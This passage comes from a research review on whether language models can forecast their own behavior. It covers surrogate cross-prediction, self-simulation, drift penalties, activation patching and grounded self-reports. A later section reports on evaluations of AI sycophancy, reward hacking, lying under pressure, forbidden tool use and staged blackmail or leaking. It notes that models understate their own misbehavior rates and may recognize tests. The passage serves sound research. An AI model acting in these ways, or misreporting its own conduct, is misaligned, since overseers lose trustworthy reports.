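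Transfer depended heavily on which models the training records came from. With records from only the four strongest models, the average AUROC on eleven unseen targets was 0.649. Adding records from three weaker models raised it to 0.814, perhaps because many of the unseen targets were also weaker and made different mistakes.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether their predictor relied only on question difficulty. They took 397 questions that some of the seven models got right and others got wrong, and compared answers to the same question, so difficulty was held constant. The predictor still ranked correct answers above wrong ones 73% of the time. But it was judging the answers themselves rather than using knowledge of a particular target. When the researchers swapped answers between models and left the original model's name in place, the predictor's scores still followed the correctness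 of the answer.

These results weaken another proposed sign of introspection. Binder and colleagues suggest that it is evidence for introspection if a self-predictor can still forecast its successes on very different questions, because superficial features of questions are unlikely to carry over. But outside predictors also transfer well to new questions. The comparison isn't exact, since these outside predictors were given the answers and Kadavath and colleagues' self-predictors were not. Even so, a self-predictor's transfer is weak evidence of introspection until an outside predictor with the same information has been tested on the same questions.

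### Learning one's level without learning one's weaknesses

A predictor can learn the target's overall level, *a*ₜ, from the target's own record but not from other models' records. AUROC doesn't measure this, because raising every forecast by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, separated the two kinds of knowledge. They trained three vision-language models to predict their own accuracy on each type of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, and tested them on types left out of training. They also trained a second copy of each model on another model's accuracy record and used this copy in place of a surrogate.

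Before training, the three models overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points. After training on their own records, their average forecasts were within about two points of their actual accuracy. When copies of the models were trained on another model's record instead, their forecasts reflected that model's accuracy. The two copies trained on a weaker model's record underestimated their own accuracy by 7.5 and 9.1 points, and the one trained on a stronger model's record overestimated its own by 7.6.

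However, the models did not learn which tasks were hard for them. Models trained on their own records were asked which of two unfamiliar kinds of task they would do better on, and they chose correctly in 48% to 68% of pairs, with more weight given to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. The copies scored 52% to 63%. Picking the task on which other models did better was right in 94% to 96% of pairs, although that method has the advantage of using actual results on the test tasks.

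In a separate analysis, Kim and Moon scored only the pairs on which a model's order was the reverse of the other models' average. Predictions based on shared difficulty are wrong on all of these pairs. The models trained on their own records got 39% to 63% right and the copies got 38% to 60%, so neither group reliably predicted how a model differs from the others.

### How to read a tie

As with Blandfort and Pawar's exam subjects, a tie at forecasting correctness is weak evidence that the target lacks self-knowledge, because both models get mostly the same questions right and wrong. An advantage of 0.01 over all questions could be noise, or it could come from a much larger advantage on the few questions where models differ. Scoring Xiao and colleagues' existing forecasts separately on questions that only some of a group of other models answer correctly could help distinguish these possibilities.

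The tie is more informative for someone who only wants to know whether to rely on an answer. It means the model that gave the answer has no special advantage in checking it. A stronger model, or a small one trained on many models' graded answers, will often predict more accurately whether the answer is correct.

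## How a model could predict itself, and what happens when its behavior changes

A model that predicts its own behavior might have learned a description of its habits, such as "I tend to name familiar animals", and reason from that. Or it might work out what it would say to the particular prompt. Binder and colleagues suggest the second explanation, which they call *self-simulation*. Researchers can't tell from accuracy scores which method a model uses, but they can look for self-simulation by changing the model's behavior or internal state and checking whether its forecasts change too.

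### From "Mount" to "Fuji" to "u"

In Binder and colleagues' example, the model has to suppose that someone asked it to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and then name the second character of its response. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates the activations for every token. After the last layer, it converts the activations at the final position into probabilities for the next token. One trip through the stack is a *forward pass*. Because the model must answer at once, it has to fit the whole forecast into a single pass:

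1. Up to some middle layer, it processes the quoted sentence much as it would if the sentence stood alone, and arrives at a representation of "Fuji".
2. Later layers work out the second character of "Fuji".
3. The model outputs "u".

The first step may require little beyond what a language model already does, since it predicts the next token at every position in the text it reads, including at the word "Mount". The second step is harder, because models often struggle to chain two inferences without writing down the first. If the two steps are separate skills, a model could have one without the other.

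Binder and colleagues take their calibration results to suggest that a model may simulate several possible responses at once. If its internal state after the first step favored "Fuji" strongly and "Everest" weakly, later layers could favor their second letters, "u" and "v", in about the same proportions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that self-simulation would count as privileged access but not as second-order computation.

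The hypothesis makes three predictions that a stored self-description does not:

- Forecasts should get worse quickly when a property depends on later words in the response.
- If the model's ordinary responses change, its forecasts should change with them, even without new training on questions about itself.
- Replacing the internal "Fuji" with "Everest" should change the forecast from "u" to "v".

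Binder and colleagues have evidence on the first two, but they left the search for the mechanism to later work on open models such as Llama 70B.

### Why long responses are hard to forecast

A model normally writes each token in a separate forward pass, with access to everything it has already written, so a 500-word story takes hundreds of passes. To forecast even the second word of a response in one pass, the model has to compute the first word and then the word that would follow it. Llama's accuracy drops steeply from the first word to the second, as one would expect if it ran out of layers for this computation.

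In early trials by Binder and colleagues, the properties that most models failed to predict also depended on longer responses. In separate tasks, a model had to predict what it would name the main character of a detective story of about 500 words, whether its review of a film called "The Appearing Sensations" would be positive, and whether its short paragraph on photosynthesis would use 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20, or more.

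Binder and colleagues attribute the failures to the number of tokens a model would have to simulate, but these tasks are not very clean tests of that explanation. A paragraph on photosynthesis will nearly always have more than 20 words, so the most-common-answer baseline for such prompts is probably close to 100% and leaves little room for improvement. The film prompt demanded strong approval or disapproval, so the first few words of the review would often reveal the verdict. A better test would keep the property the same and vary how far into the response it is determined, as the comparison of first, second and third words does.

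*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) assumes that language models cannot run themselves internally to see what they would output, so they must estimate it. It tests whether models can predict how hard a question will be for them, whether they will refuse to answer, and what associations they will produce. Current models did poorly, sometimes replying to the quoted message instead of predicting the reply.

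Models can fail to predict themselves even when the behavior is short. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a test by Laine and colleagues in which models had to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would use in a decision. All the models scored only marginally above chance, although simulating a single short decision might have revealed the rule. Models may need practice before they can use self-simulation, even where it is feasible, which would fit the large gains from training that Binder and colleagues found.

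### Forecasting a choice that follows long reasoning

One result seems to show a model forecasting the outcome of a long response. It comes from Introspect-Bench, the set of tests that Naphade and colleagues built. Besides naming a particular word of a response, the tests include recognizing which of several paraphrased prompts produced a response, and guessing a secret word from clues the model wrote itself. For another test, the researchers collected 196 ethical dilemmas on which three other models disagreed, each with two options, A and B. They then obtained three sets of probabilities from the model under test:

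- *p*, the probabilities it gave after reasoning in writing, averaged over ten runs
- *p*′, its forecast of those probabilities, made without written reasoning
- *p*\*, the probabilities it gave when it answered the dilemma immediately.

They compared these using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

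For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the forecast was much closer to the reasoned choice than the immediate answer was. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models can access their long-term behavior without writing it out.

But a forecaster can do well on this measure by being cautious. Suppose a model chooses A with 60% probability after reasoning, but with 95% probability when it answers immediately. The divergence between the two is 0.56. A forecast of 50%, which contains no information about the dilemma, diverges from the answer after reasoning by only 0.02. GPT-5.2 could have scored well by expecting reasoning to make its answers less extreme, and this test doesn't rule out that reasoning has the same effect on other models. Comparing its forecasts with its immediate answers, adjusted toward 50%, would help to rule out this explanation for its score.

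Naphade and colleagues looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They measured how strongly the model leaned toward A or B at each layer, and found that results for the forecasting and immediate prompts began to differ at layer 60. At that layer, the model's attention, the operation that draws information from earlier tokens, was more spread out during forecasting, with entropy higher by 0.53 on average (p < 10⁻¹²).

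They then tested whether the attention pattern mattered by copying it from the forecasting run into the immediate run. In a sample dilemma, this reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two runs. This is causal evidence that the attention pattern influences the forecast, but it leaves about three-quarters of the difference unexplained. It also doesn't show that the pattern has to do with self-knowledge. The forecasting prompt mentions step-by-step reasoning and the model's biases, so it might spread attention just as much if it were about another model. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that the spread leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, which would mean the model is thinking about the question better rather than simulating a later answer.

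### Retraining GPT-4o on Claude's answers

Binder and colleagues tested the second prediction of self-simulation by changing the behavior of a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict itself. They finetuned it further on 1,000 responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary prompts, none of which asked about the model's own behavior. They wanted to change GPT-4o's responses while keeping them sensible, not to make it a copy of Claude.

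In the researchers' illustration, the self-predictor first continues "France, Japan, Portugal" with "Somalia" and later with "China", so the correct forecast for the second character changes from "o" to "h". On held-out prompts where GPT-4o's response had changed, its forecasts matched the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. The difference remained after the researchers corrected for changes in entropy. Results were similar for GPT-4 but weak for GPT-3.5.

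GPT-4o's forecasts moved toward its new behavior, which is good evidence that ordinary responses and forecasts depend partly on the same mechanisms. If it had relied on a fixed description from its earlier training, its forecasts should have kept matching its old behavior. The link is weak, though, since at least 43% of the forecasts matched neither the old response nor the new one. It is also fragile, because the models lost their ability to predict themselves when the researchers used more of Claude's responses. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce this loss, but the researchers left them out to keep the experiment simple.

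#### No surrogate saw the same answers

Binder and colleagues don't report training a surrogate on the same 1,000 answers. They argue, plausibly but without measuring it, that another model would be unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts, so success at forecasting the change is indirect evidence of introspection.

The missing control would take a model that had already learned to forecast GPT-4o, such as the cross-trained Llama, finetune it on the same answers from Claude, and test its forecasts of the retrained GPT-4o's responses. If its forecasts moved toward the new responses as much as GPT-4o's did, another model could have learned about the change from the finetuning data, perhaps because both models learned to expect answers like Claude's. If Llama's forecasts moved less, GPT-4o would have an advantage, although part of it could come from different models learning different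 things from the same text.

An easier check would compare GPT-4o's forecasts with Claude's responses to the test prompts. If the forecasts matched Claude's responses better than they matched the retrained GPT-4o's, the second round of finetuning would mainly have taught GPT-4o to forecast Claude.

A smaller experiment by Naphade and colleagues has the same limitation. They finetuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words, then asked it what its first or second word would be. It learned to name the assigned words, though its training had never included such a question. However, the words were in the training data, so any other model given those 500 examples could have learned them too.

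### Explanations that follow current behavior

In both of these experiments, researchers deliberately changed the model's answers. Guo and colleagues instead studied the accidental drift that occurs when a model learns to explain itself. Most of their experiments used Qwen3-8B, which had to say whether its answer would change if someone removed part of the prompt, and what the answer would then be. They trained separate models for three tasks:

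| Task | Part removed | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | A hint that names an option | A, B, C or D |
| Moral judgments of Reddit posts | Instructions that frame the story | The writer was or wasn't in the wrong |
| Requests that a model might refuse | A description of the user, such as a sex-education teacher | Refuse or comply |

Without training, Qwen gave fully correct explanations only 14% to 18% of the time, even with examples in its prompt.

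#### Training with a penalty on drift

Guo and colleagues recorded the original model *M*₀'s behavior and turned it into explanations. They then trained a copy, *M*, to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to give the recorded explanation *e* in reply to question *q*. The second is the drift penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities for its answers *y* to ordinary prompts *x* move away from the original model's. The weight *λ* was 1 in the main experiments. The researchers never updated the explanations, so they always described the original model.

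The penalty reduced drift but didn't eliminate it. During training on the exam questions, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's about 86% of the time. Without the penalty, the figure fell to about 54%.

When training changes a model's behavior, its recorded explanations can become wrong. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, so its recorded explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B either way, the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would not change the answer. On held-out items where the old and new explanations differed, models trained with the penalty favored the explanation that matched their current behavior in 79% of cases for exam questions, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals.

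Overall, Qwen's explanations on exam questions matched its current behavior about 88% of the time and the original model's behavior 78.5% of the time. The models therefore described themselves more accurately than they described the model their training labels were based on. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. They also found it on exam questions in four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B.

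Without the penalty, the result reversed, and explanations matched the original model better. One plausible reason is that a model in training benefits from reading off its current answers only if they usually agree with its labels. This strategy usually works at 86% agreement, but at 54% the model does better by learning how the original behaved. This would also explain why the finetuned models that Blandfort and Pawar studied partly described their own past behavior. But a drift penalty doesn't guarantee a self-prediction advantage, since a similar one didn't help in Karvonen and colleagues' CHIVE experiment.

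#### How well the labels must match

To test whether it matters that labels match the model's current behavior, Guo and colleagues generated new labels at every training step. They made a chosen share of the labels match that behavior and replaced the rest with random wrong answers. When at least 70% of the labels were correct, the model explained its current behavior better than the original model's behavior. When 60% or fewer were correct, it explained neither well. In every case, its behavior matched the original model's about half the time, so the difference came from the labels and not from how far the model had drifted.

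The 70% threshold is not a general rule. The labels in this test came from the current model, so a model that simply learned them would describe itself. The test measures how many random errors this learning can tolerate. It also used a learning rate five times higher than in the main experiments, because at the usual rate even many wrong labels did little harm.

Other results don't fit the explanation based on agreement. Higher learning rates made the model drift further from its labels, which should have weakened the coupling, but the coupling got stronger. With low-rank adaptation, coupling appeared only at rank 96 or above, although behavior drifted at lower ranks too. Binder and colleagues trained Llama at rank 32, and it still predicted itself better than its surrogates did, so a self-prediction advantage may not require this coupling. In a conference abstract, Guo and colleagues wrote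 that coupling occurs only when labels stay similar enough to behavior, but in the full paper, they call agreement an important factor and list the learning-rate result as evidence against the hypothesis.

#### Labels from another model

Guo and colleagues also replaced Qwen's labels with ones that described Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose correct explanations differ from Qwen's on nearly half of the questions. The penalty kept Qwen's behavior close to the original Qwen's. Even when every label came from Llama, Qwen's explanations matched its own behavior better than they matched Llama's. They matched its own behavior 69% of the time, compared with 88% when the labels were Qwen's.

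Surrogates in cross-prediction tests similarly train on labels that describe another model. The mechanism that helps a model predict itself could therefore make a surrogate less accurate, if the surrogate keeps basing its predictions on its own answers. The drift penalty may have strengthened this tendency in Qwen, since models trained without it followed their labels more closely than their own behavior. That would be a reason to train surrogates without the penalty.

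#### A second copy as the outsider

The trained model might explain its current behavior well only because that behavior had become easier to explain. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the trained model's behavior and explanations. The copy explained the trained model's behavior correctly 78.5% of the time, no better than the trained model had explained the original's, so the new behavior was not easier to learn.

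The first model explained its own behavior correctly about 88% of the time, nearly ten percentage points more often than the second copy did, although both started with the same weights and only the second copy had trained on labels for the first model's new behavior. The second copy also explained its own behavior better than the first model's. General similarity between the models can't account for these results, because they differ only in what they learned during finetuning.

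This control doesn't show how well an unrelated or stronger model would do. Guo and colleagues didn't test an outsider from another model family, and a better learner might have closed the gap.

#### Answers to nonsense questions

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen new behavior that it could not have learned from real facts. They trained it to answer nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" a fictional classification gives to a "sorvian crystal specimen". They also trained it to explain its answers to real exam questions, but the training data included no explanations for answers to the nonsense questions.

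The model correctly explained the effect of hints on 90.5% of the nonsense questions from its training and on 79.8% of new ones. The new questions test self-simulation better. They have no correct answers, the model's choices without a hint were spread almost evenly over the four letters, and a correct explanation had to name the letter it would choose, so a general description of the model's habits would help little.

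A version of Qwen that had never trained on nonsense questions forecast these answers no better than chance. The researchers didn't test an outside model trained on answers to other nonsense questions, but that training probably wouldn't have helped much.

Guo and colleagues then mixed explanation training with more realistic data, including ordinary chatbot conversations and unusually warm replies. As the models' behavior drifted, their explanations changed with it. The researchers still trained each model on only one kind of explanation, so it is unclear whether a model that learned to explain the effect of hints could also explain other behavior, such as its refusals.

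### Shifting the answer and the explanation together

If a model uses the same computation to answer a question and to explain its answer, interfering with that computation should affect both. Guo and colleagues tested this by *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They paired exam questions that had the same hint but different effects: removing it would change the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied the activations for one token at one layer from the first question to the second, and did the same for the questions about the hint. They measured the effect as

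$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{recipient}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{recipient}}}$$

where *ℓ* is the model's score for an output in the patched run, the run that received the activations or the run that supplied them. The result is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully reproduces the source's output.

Across layers and tokens, the effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the drift penalty. The correlation was 0.53 without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. Some correlation is expected because both prompts contain the same question and hint, so changing an important word should affect both outputs. But the model trained without the penalty had also learned to explain the original's behavior, so the higher correlation with the penalty suggests that the penalty led the model to reuse more of the computation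 behind its answers.

The evidence is weaker for the part of the explanation that most needs self-simulation. The 0.89 correlation is for the answer the model gives with the hint present, but to explain itself the model has to name the answer it would give without the hint. For that answer, the effects correlated only when the researchers copied activations from a question where the answer would change to one where it wouldn't, and they were at most about half as large. Some of this may be noise, since the prompts no longer contained all the same tokens, but the researchers could not explain why the direction of copying mattered.

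### Testing whether a report and a decision share a cause

An explanation can be accurate without resulting from the process it describes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a self-report *grounded* if the process it describes causes it, and propose a way to test this without reading the report. They trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictional characters with randomly planted preferences, as in Plunkett and colleagues' earlier experiment. They never asked the models to describe these preferences during training.

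The largest model, Qwen3-32B, learned to follow the planted preferences before it could accurately describe how it chose. At an early checkpoint, the preferences behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted ones, but its reports correlated with the preferences behind its choices at only about 0.25. At a later checkpoint, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of the finetuning layer by layer to see what had changed. The later checkpoint stored the preferences five or six layers earlier in the network. In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, finetuning every layer gave poor reports, but finetuning only the first 10, 15 or 20 gave much better ones. Restricting training to later layers did not help. This fits self-simulation, which requires the model to reach the relevant state early enough for later layers to turn it into words.

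The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character's preferences. Both models in a pair learned from the same data, one starting from the early checkpoint and the other from the later one. Both chose accurately, but only the model built on the later checkpoint reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every component of the new finetuning mattered for making choices and for reporting preferences. They compared the two sets of estimates by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

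The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.36. As a causal check, the researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed a twelfth to an eighth as many components as the others to recover the same share of the finetuning's effect.

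Every accurate reporter was built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the early checkpoint, so anything else that changed between the checkpoints could also have raised the similarity. Atkinson and colleagues therefore compared 100 characters within the early checkpoint, which described some characters' preferences more accurately than others'. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. The scores for individual models also overlap, so the method can distinguish groups of models but can't reliably classify a single one.

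### Accurate reports without the right cause

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show that a model's self-reports can be accurate but poorly grounded. They finetuned small models to report the activation of a single neuron at a particular word. The reports closely matched the neuron's natural values on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports often didn't track the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had apparently learned to estimate the value from other information that usually accompanied it. The researchers call this *causal bypass*.

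Adding such replacements to training fixed most of the problem. The models learned to report the replaced values, and their reports of natural values also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

The researchers also tried switching off the finetuning while the model read the text and switching it on only for the question, so that the model being described stayed unchanged. The reports of natural values were still accurate, but when a value was replaced, the reports no longer reflected the replacement at all. At least in these small models, a grounded report required changes to how the model processed the text. If the same is true of forecasts, researchers may not be able to train a model to predict itself by self-simulation without also changing how it ordinarily processes text.

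A self-predictor could bypass its own response in the same way. It might learn that certain lists of animals go with the letter "e" without ever representing "bear". Its forecasts would be accurate as long as its behavior stayed the same, and only an intervention or a change in behavior would reveal that it was bypassing its response.

### Shared machinery without an advantage

A model can use the same machinery for its behavior and its forecasts without outperforming an outsider. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, for example, anyone with the training choices could estimate the planted preferences by regression. The experiments differ in which of the two they tested:

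| Experiment | Shared machinery | Advantage over an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, main comparison | Not tested | Yes, over cross-trained surrogates |
| Binder and colleagues, Claude's answers | Indirect evidence: forecasts move with behavior | Not tested |
| Guo and colleagues, exam questions | Yes, from patching, but weaker for the answer without the hint | Yes, over a second copy of Qwen3-8B |
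| Naphade and colleagues | Attention affects forecasts, but perhaps not through self-knowledge | Yes on average, over models without training on the target |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Yes, when comparing groups of models | Not tested |

Only Guo and colleagues have direct evidence of both in the same model, and that model can do most of the task by answering an exam question without the hint.

Patching a surrogate could connect the two questions. Suppose a surrogate must forecast the second letter of the word a target would produce after "Near the summits of Mount". The target would say "Fuji", but the surrogate's own continuation is "Everest", and it wrongly forecasts "v". If replacing its internal representation of "Everest" with that of "Fuji" changed the forecast to "u", the surrogate would be simulating itself when it should be forecasting the target. Its error would then be weak evidence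 about whether a better outsider could have learned the right answer from the records.

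## Forecasting conduct in realistic evaluations from outside

People who deploy a model often care less about any single response than about how often the model gives in to a user who is wrong, lies when its instructions push it to, or breaks a company's rules. To forecast such conduct, a predictor has to estimate its rate in each situation.

Blandfort and Pawar ran the broadest test of whether models can forecast their own rates. They compared fifteen prediction methods on a pool of twelve models. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each count twice in this pool, once with reasoning and once without. The other six are smaller models, such as Llama-3.3-70B. The pool went through nine evaluations:

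| Evaluation | Behavior measured |
|---|---|
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees |
| Reward hacking | Choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points |
| DiscrimEval | Treating applicants differently by demographic group, for example for a loan |
| MASK | Asserting something the model doesn't believe, under pressure from its instructions |
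| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under growing pressure |
| τ² policy | Taking an action that an airline's rules forbid, as its customer-service agent |
| τ² transfer | Passing the airline's customer to a human |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die, in staged scenarios |

### Scoring a forecast of a rate

In the sycophancy evaluation, each situation is one of 57 exam subjects. The model answers 20 questions on the subject, and whenever it is right, a user insists that a different option is correct. The rate for that subject is the share of correct answers the model then abandons. A predictor estimates this rate for every subject, and Blandfort and Pawar calculate the correlation between the estimates and the measured rates.

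Correlation measures whether forecasts rise and fall with the true rates, but not whether they are too high or too low overall. Forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% for subjects with true rates of 40%, 50% and 60% correlate perfectly, although each is 30 points too low. The researchers therefore measured this kind of error separately. Correlation is undefined for a predictor that gives the same number for every subject, and they scored it as zero.

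The development set contained 34 of the subjects, and the test set the other 23.

Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would change its answer 0% of the time in every subject when researchers only described the situation. When they showed it the exact questions, its forecasts correlated with its behavior at +0.20. Other models' average rate of giving in correlated with Llama's rate at +0.37, and this average can be calculated without querying Llama.

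### Forecasts by the target and by outsiders

Over all the models and evaluations, the average correlations were:

| What the predictor has | Whose behavior the question is about | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The target itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | Capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The target's measured rates in other situations | The target itself | +0.19 |
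| The same rates, read by an outside analyst | The target | +0.28 |
| The exact questions | The target itself | +0.24 |
| The exact questions | Capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact questions, put to the other models | Each of those models itself | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates in the same situations | No question asked | +0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions improved the forecasts. Forecasts were about as accurate when a model was asked about AI agents in general as when it was asked about itself. The paired difference was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.03, so any benefit from asking about the model itself is small.

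The other models' answers predicted the target better than its own answers did, although each of those models was describing itself. Averaging probably accounts for part of that lead, because it cancels some of the individual models' errors. The lead disappears when models are compared one at a time, with a model's answers correlating at +0.27 with its own behavior and at +0.25 with another model's.

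Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether the difference between a model's forecast for itself and its forecast for AI agents in general reflects self-knowledge. Suppose a model forecasts a higher rate of giving in for itself than for AI agents in general on law questions, but not on chemistry. If asking about "you" draws on self-knowledge, that model should also give in more than other models on law. On the development data, the correlation between these two differences ranged from −0.03 to +0.05 across four versions of the questions, and none of the correlations was distinguishable from zero.

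Forecasts from the exact questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with the target's behavior (interval +0.05 to +0.20) after the researchers accounted for the average behavior of other models. The correlation was strongest for sycophancy and DiscrimEval. It might reflect a little self-knowledge, but a model could also achieve it by noticing something in the questions that affects how AI assistants generally behave and that this pool's average doesn't capture.

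#### A lower number, not a better one

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. The difference was nine points when they had the exact questions. Blandfort and Pawar call this a favorable bias and recommend the general question, which removes much of it.

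Asking about AI agents in general doesn't always give a more accurate forecast, however. For reward hacking, forecasts from a description were two points too low on average when models described themselves and 31 points too high when they described AI agents in general.

More explicit wording could strengthen the denials. When the researchers explained that they were measuring how often a model picks a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for itself fell from 75% to 0%.

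#### Larger models

On the four evaluations used to compare model sizes, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for larger models than for smaller ones, though the interval (−0.12 to +0.17) doesn't rule out a meaningful improvement. With the exact questions, larger models scored +0.36 and smaller ones +0.32, but the larger models did just as well when the question was about AI agents in general.

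### Letting an outsider read the target's record

Claude Sonnet 4, the outside analyst in the table, used a target's measured rates in some situations to forecast its rates in the others. The target did the same with its own rates and was less accurate by about 0.10 in the paired comparison (interval 0.02 to 0.19).

Sonnet 4 might have been better at extrapolating from numbers. To check, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read the record of every model in the group, including its own, on five evaluations. Forecasts correlated with the measured rates at +0.24 when a model read its own record and at +0.25 when it read another model's. Because each model read all six records, differences in forecasting skill can't explain why models did no better with their own.

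This comparison is the closest in the study to a cross-prediction test. The self-predictor and the outsider have the same evidence, and every model takes both roles. But the evidence is only listed in the prompt, as a set of rates, and no model was trained on it. A model might need training before it can combine such a record with any information it has about itself.

A related check on exam subjects suggests that outsiders make mistakes because their forecasts about another model lean toward their own behavior. Each of the six models saw the exact questions and forecast how well a named model would do. Model A's forecasts about model B matched A's own results (+0.28) better than B's (+0.21). Binder and colleagues' surrogates had the same bias, even after training on thousands of examples about another model. On exam subjects, this bias seemed to make models better at forecasting themselves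 in the development data, but the advantage almost vanished on the test set.

### How much there is for a model to know

The best predictor in the table was the average behavior of the other models. How much does it leave unexplained? Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a behavior that is specific to one model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where *r*_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r*_pool is 0.60 and *c* is 0.75, the ratio is 0.80. The average then explains 0.80² = 64% of the variation that isn't noise, which leaves 36% specific to the model. Without the correction for noise, the estimate would be 1 − 0.60² = 64%, because random error would count as individuality.

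The estimates vary widely:

| Evaluation | Situations in the test set | Model-specific share | Target's forecast from exact questions | Other models' average behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 23 | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.83 |
| Reward hacking | 23 | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.89 |
| PropensityBench | 10 | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.46 |
| τ² transfer | 7 | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| DiscrimEval | 33 | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
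| τ² policy | 7 | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 |

A null result on exam subjects is hardly informative because the share is only 0.04. When the share is 0.97, general knowledge of AI assistants barely helps, so a model that knew its own habits would clearly stand out. A null result is then evidence that the model lacks this knowledge or can't express it.

The evaluation with the highest share is also one of the least well measured, because the τ² policy test set has only seven situations. With seven points, the correlation between two unrelated sets of numbers falls between about −0.75 and +0.75 in 95% of cases. Averaging over models helps only partly, because they were all tested on the same seven situations. The noise ceiling corrects for noise in each rate but not for the small number of situations. The share of 0.97 could therefore be much too high.

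The task was also harder because a model forecasting its own behavior on τ² was given only the start of a conversation that could run to 40 steps. Even if it could predict how it usually responds, it might not predict what a persistent customer would say.

DiscrimEval gives more convincing evidence. It has 33 situations, each decision takes a single response, and the model sees everything that defines the situation. Although about three-quarters of the behavior is model-specific, models scored +0.26 both when forecasting themselves and when forecasting AI agents in general. However, the researchers had to drop five of the twelve models because their measured rates were too noisy.

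Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never misbehaved in the agentic misalignment scenarios, in 480 runs at each reasoning setting, so there was no pattern to forecast and they couldn't be scored. They may be equally safe elsewhere, or they may have recognized the test.

### Training models on their own rates

Blandfort and Pawar then tried to teach models about their own conduct. They used yes-or-no questions from 151 categories that Anthropic had generated with language models. Answering "yes" affirms the tested behavior in some questions, and answering "no" affirms it in others. If a model affirms a behavior 80% of the time when that means saying "yes" and 50% when it means saying "no", its *acquiescence gap* is 30 points. This gap varies greatly between models, which makes it a good test of self-knowledge.

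The researchers finetuned models with low-rank adaptation on three kinds of data:

- **Rates:** the model saw several similar questions and had to say how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct reply was its measured rate, such as 83.
- **Differences:** the model had to say how many more or fewer times it would answer "yes" than a typical model, for example −17.
- **Single responses:** the model forecast a property of its next response to one prompt, as in Binder and colleagues' experiment. This set had 30,000 examples.

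After training on rates, models forecast their gaps in 40 new categories much better:

| Model | Correlation before training | After, with its new behavior | After, with its old behavior | Change in the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

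Training also changed the behavior. Llama's gaps moved by 27 points, and Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes its behavior before training. Their figures show this for Qwen, whose forecasts fit its old behavior better than its new one. The figures as labeled show the opposite for Llama, so either the labels or the description must be wrong.

#### How far the gains spread

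To see whether the training helped elsewhere, the researchers asked the models trained on rates to forecast their behavior on the evaluations from the main study. On DiscrimEval, self-reports improved for all four models, by 0.04 to 0.41. But training had also made some models behave more like the rest of the pool, and a more typical model is easier to forecast without any self-knowledge. The researchers therefore subtracted the change in how well other models' average behavior predicted each model:

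| Model | Gain in self-report | Gain for other models' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.41 | +0.12 | +0.29 |
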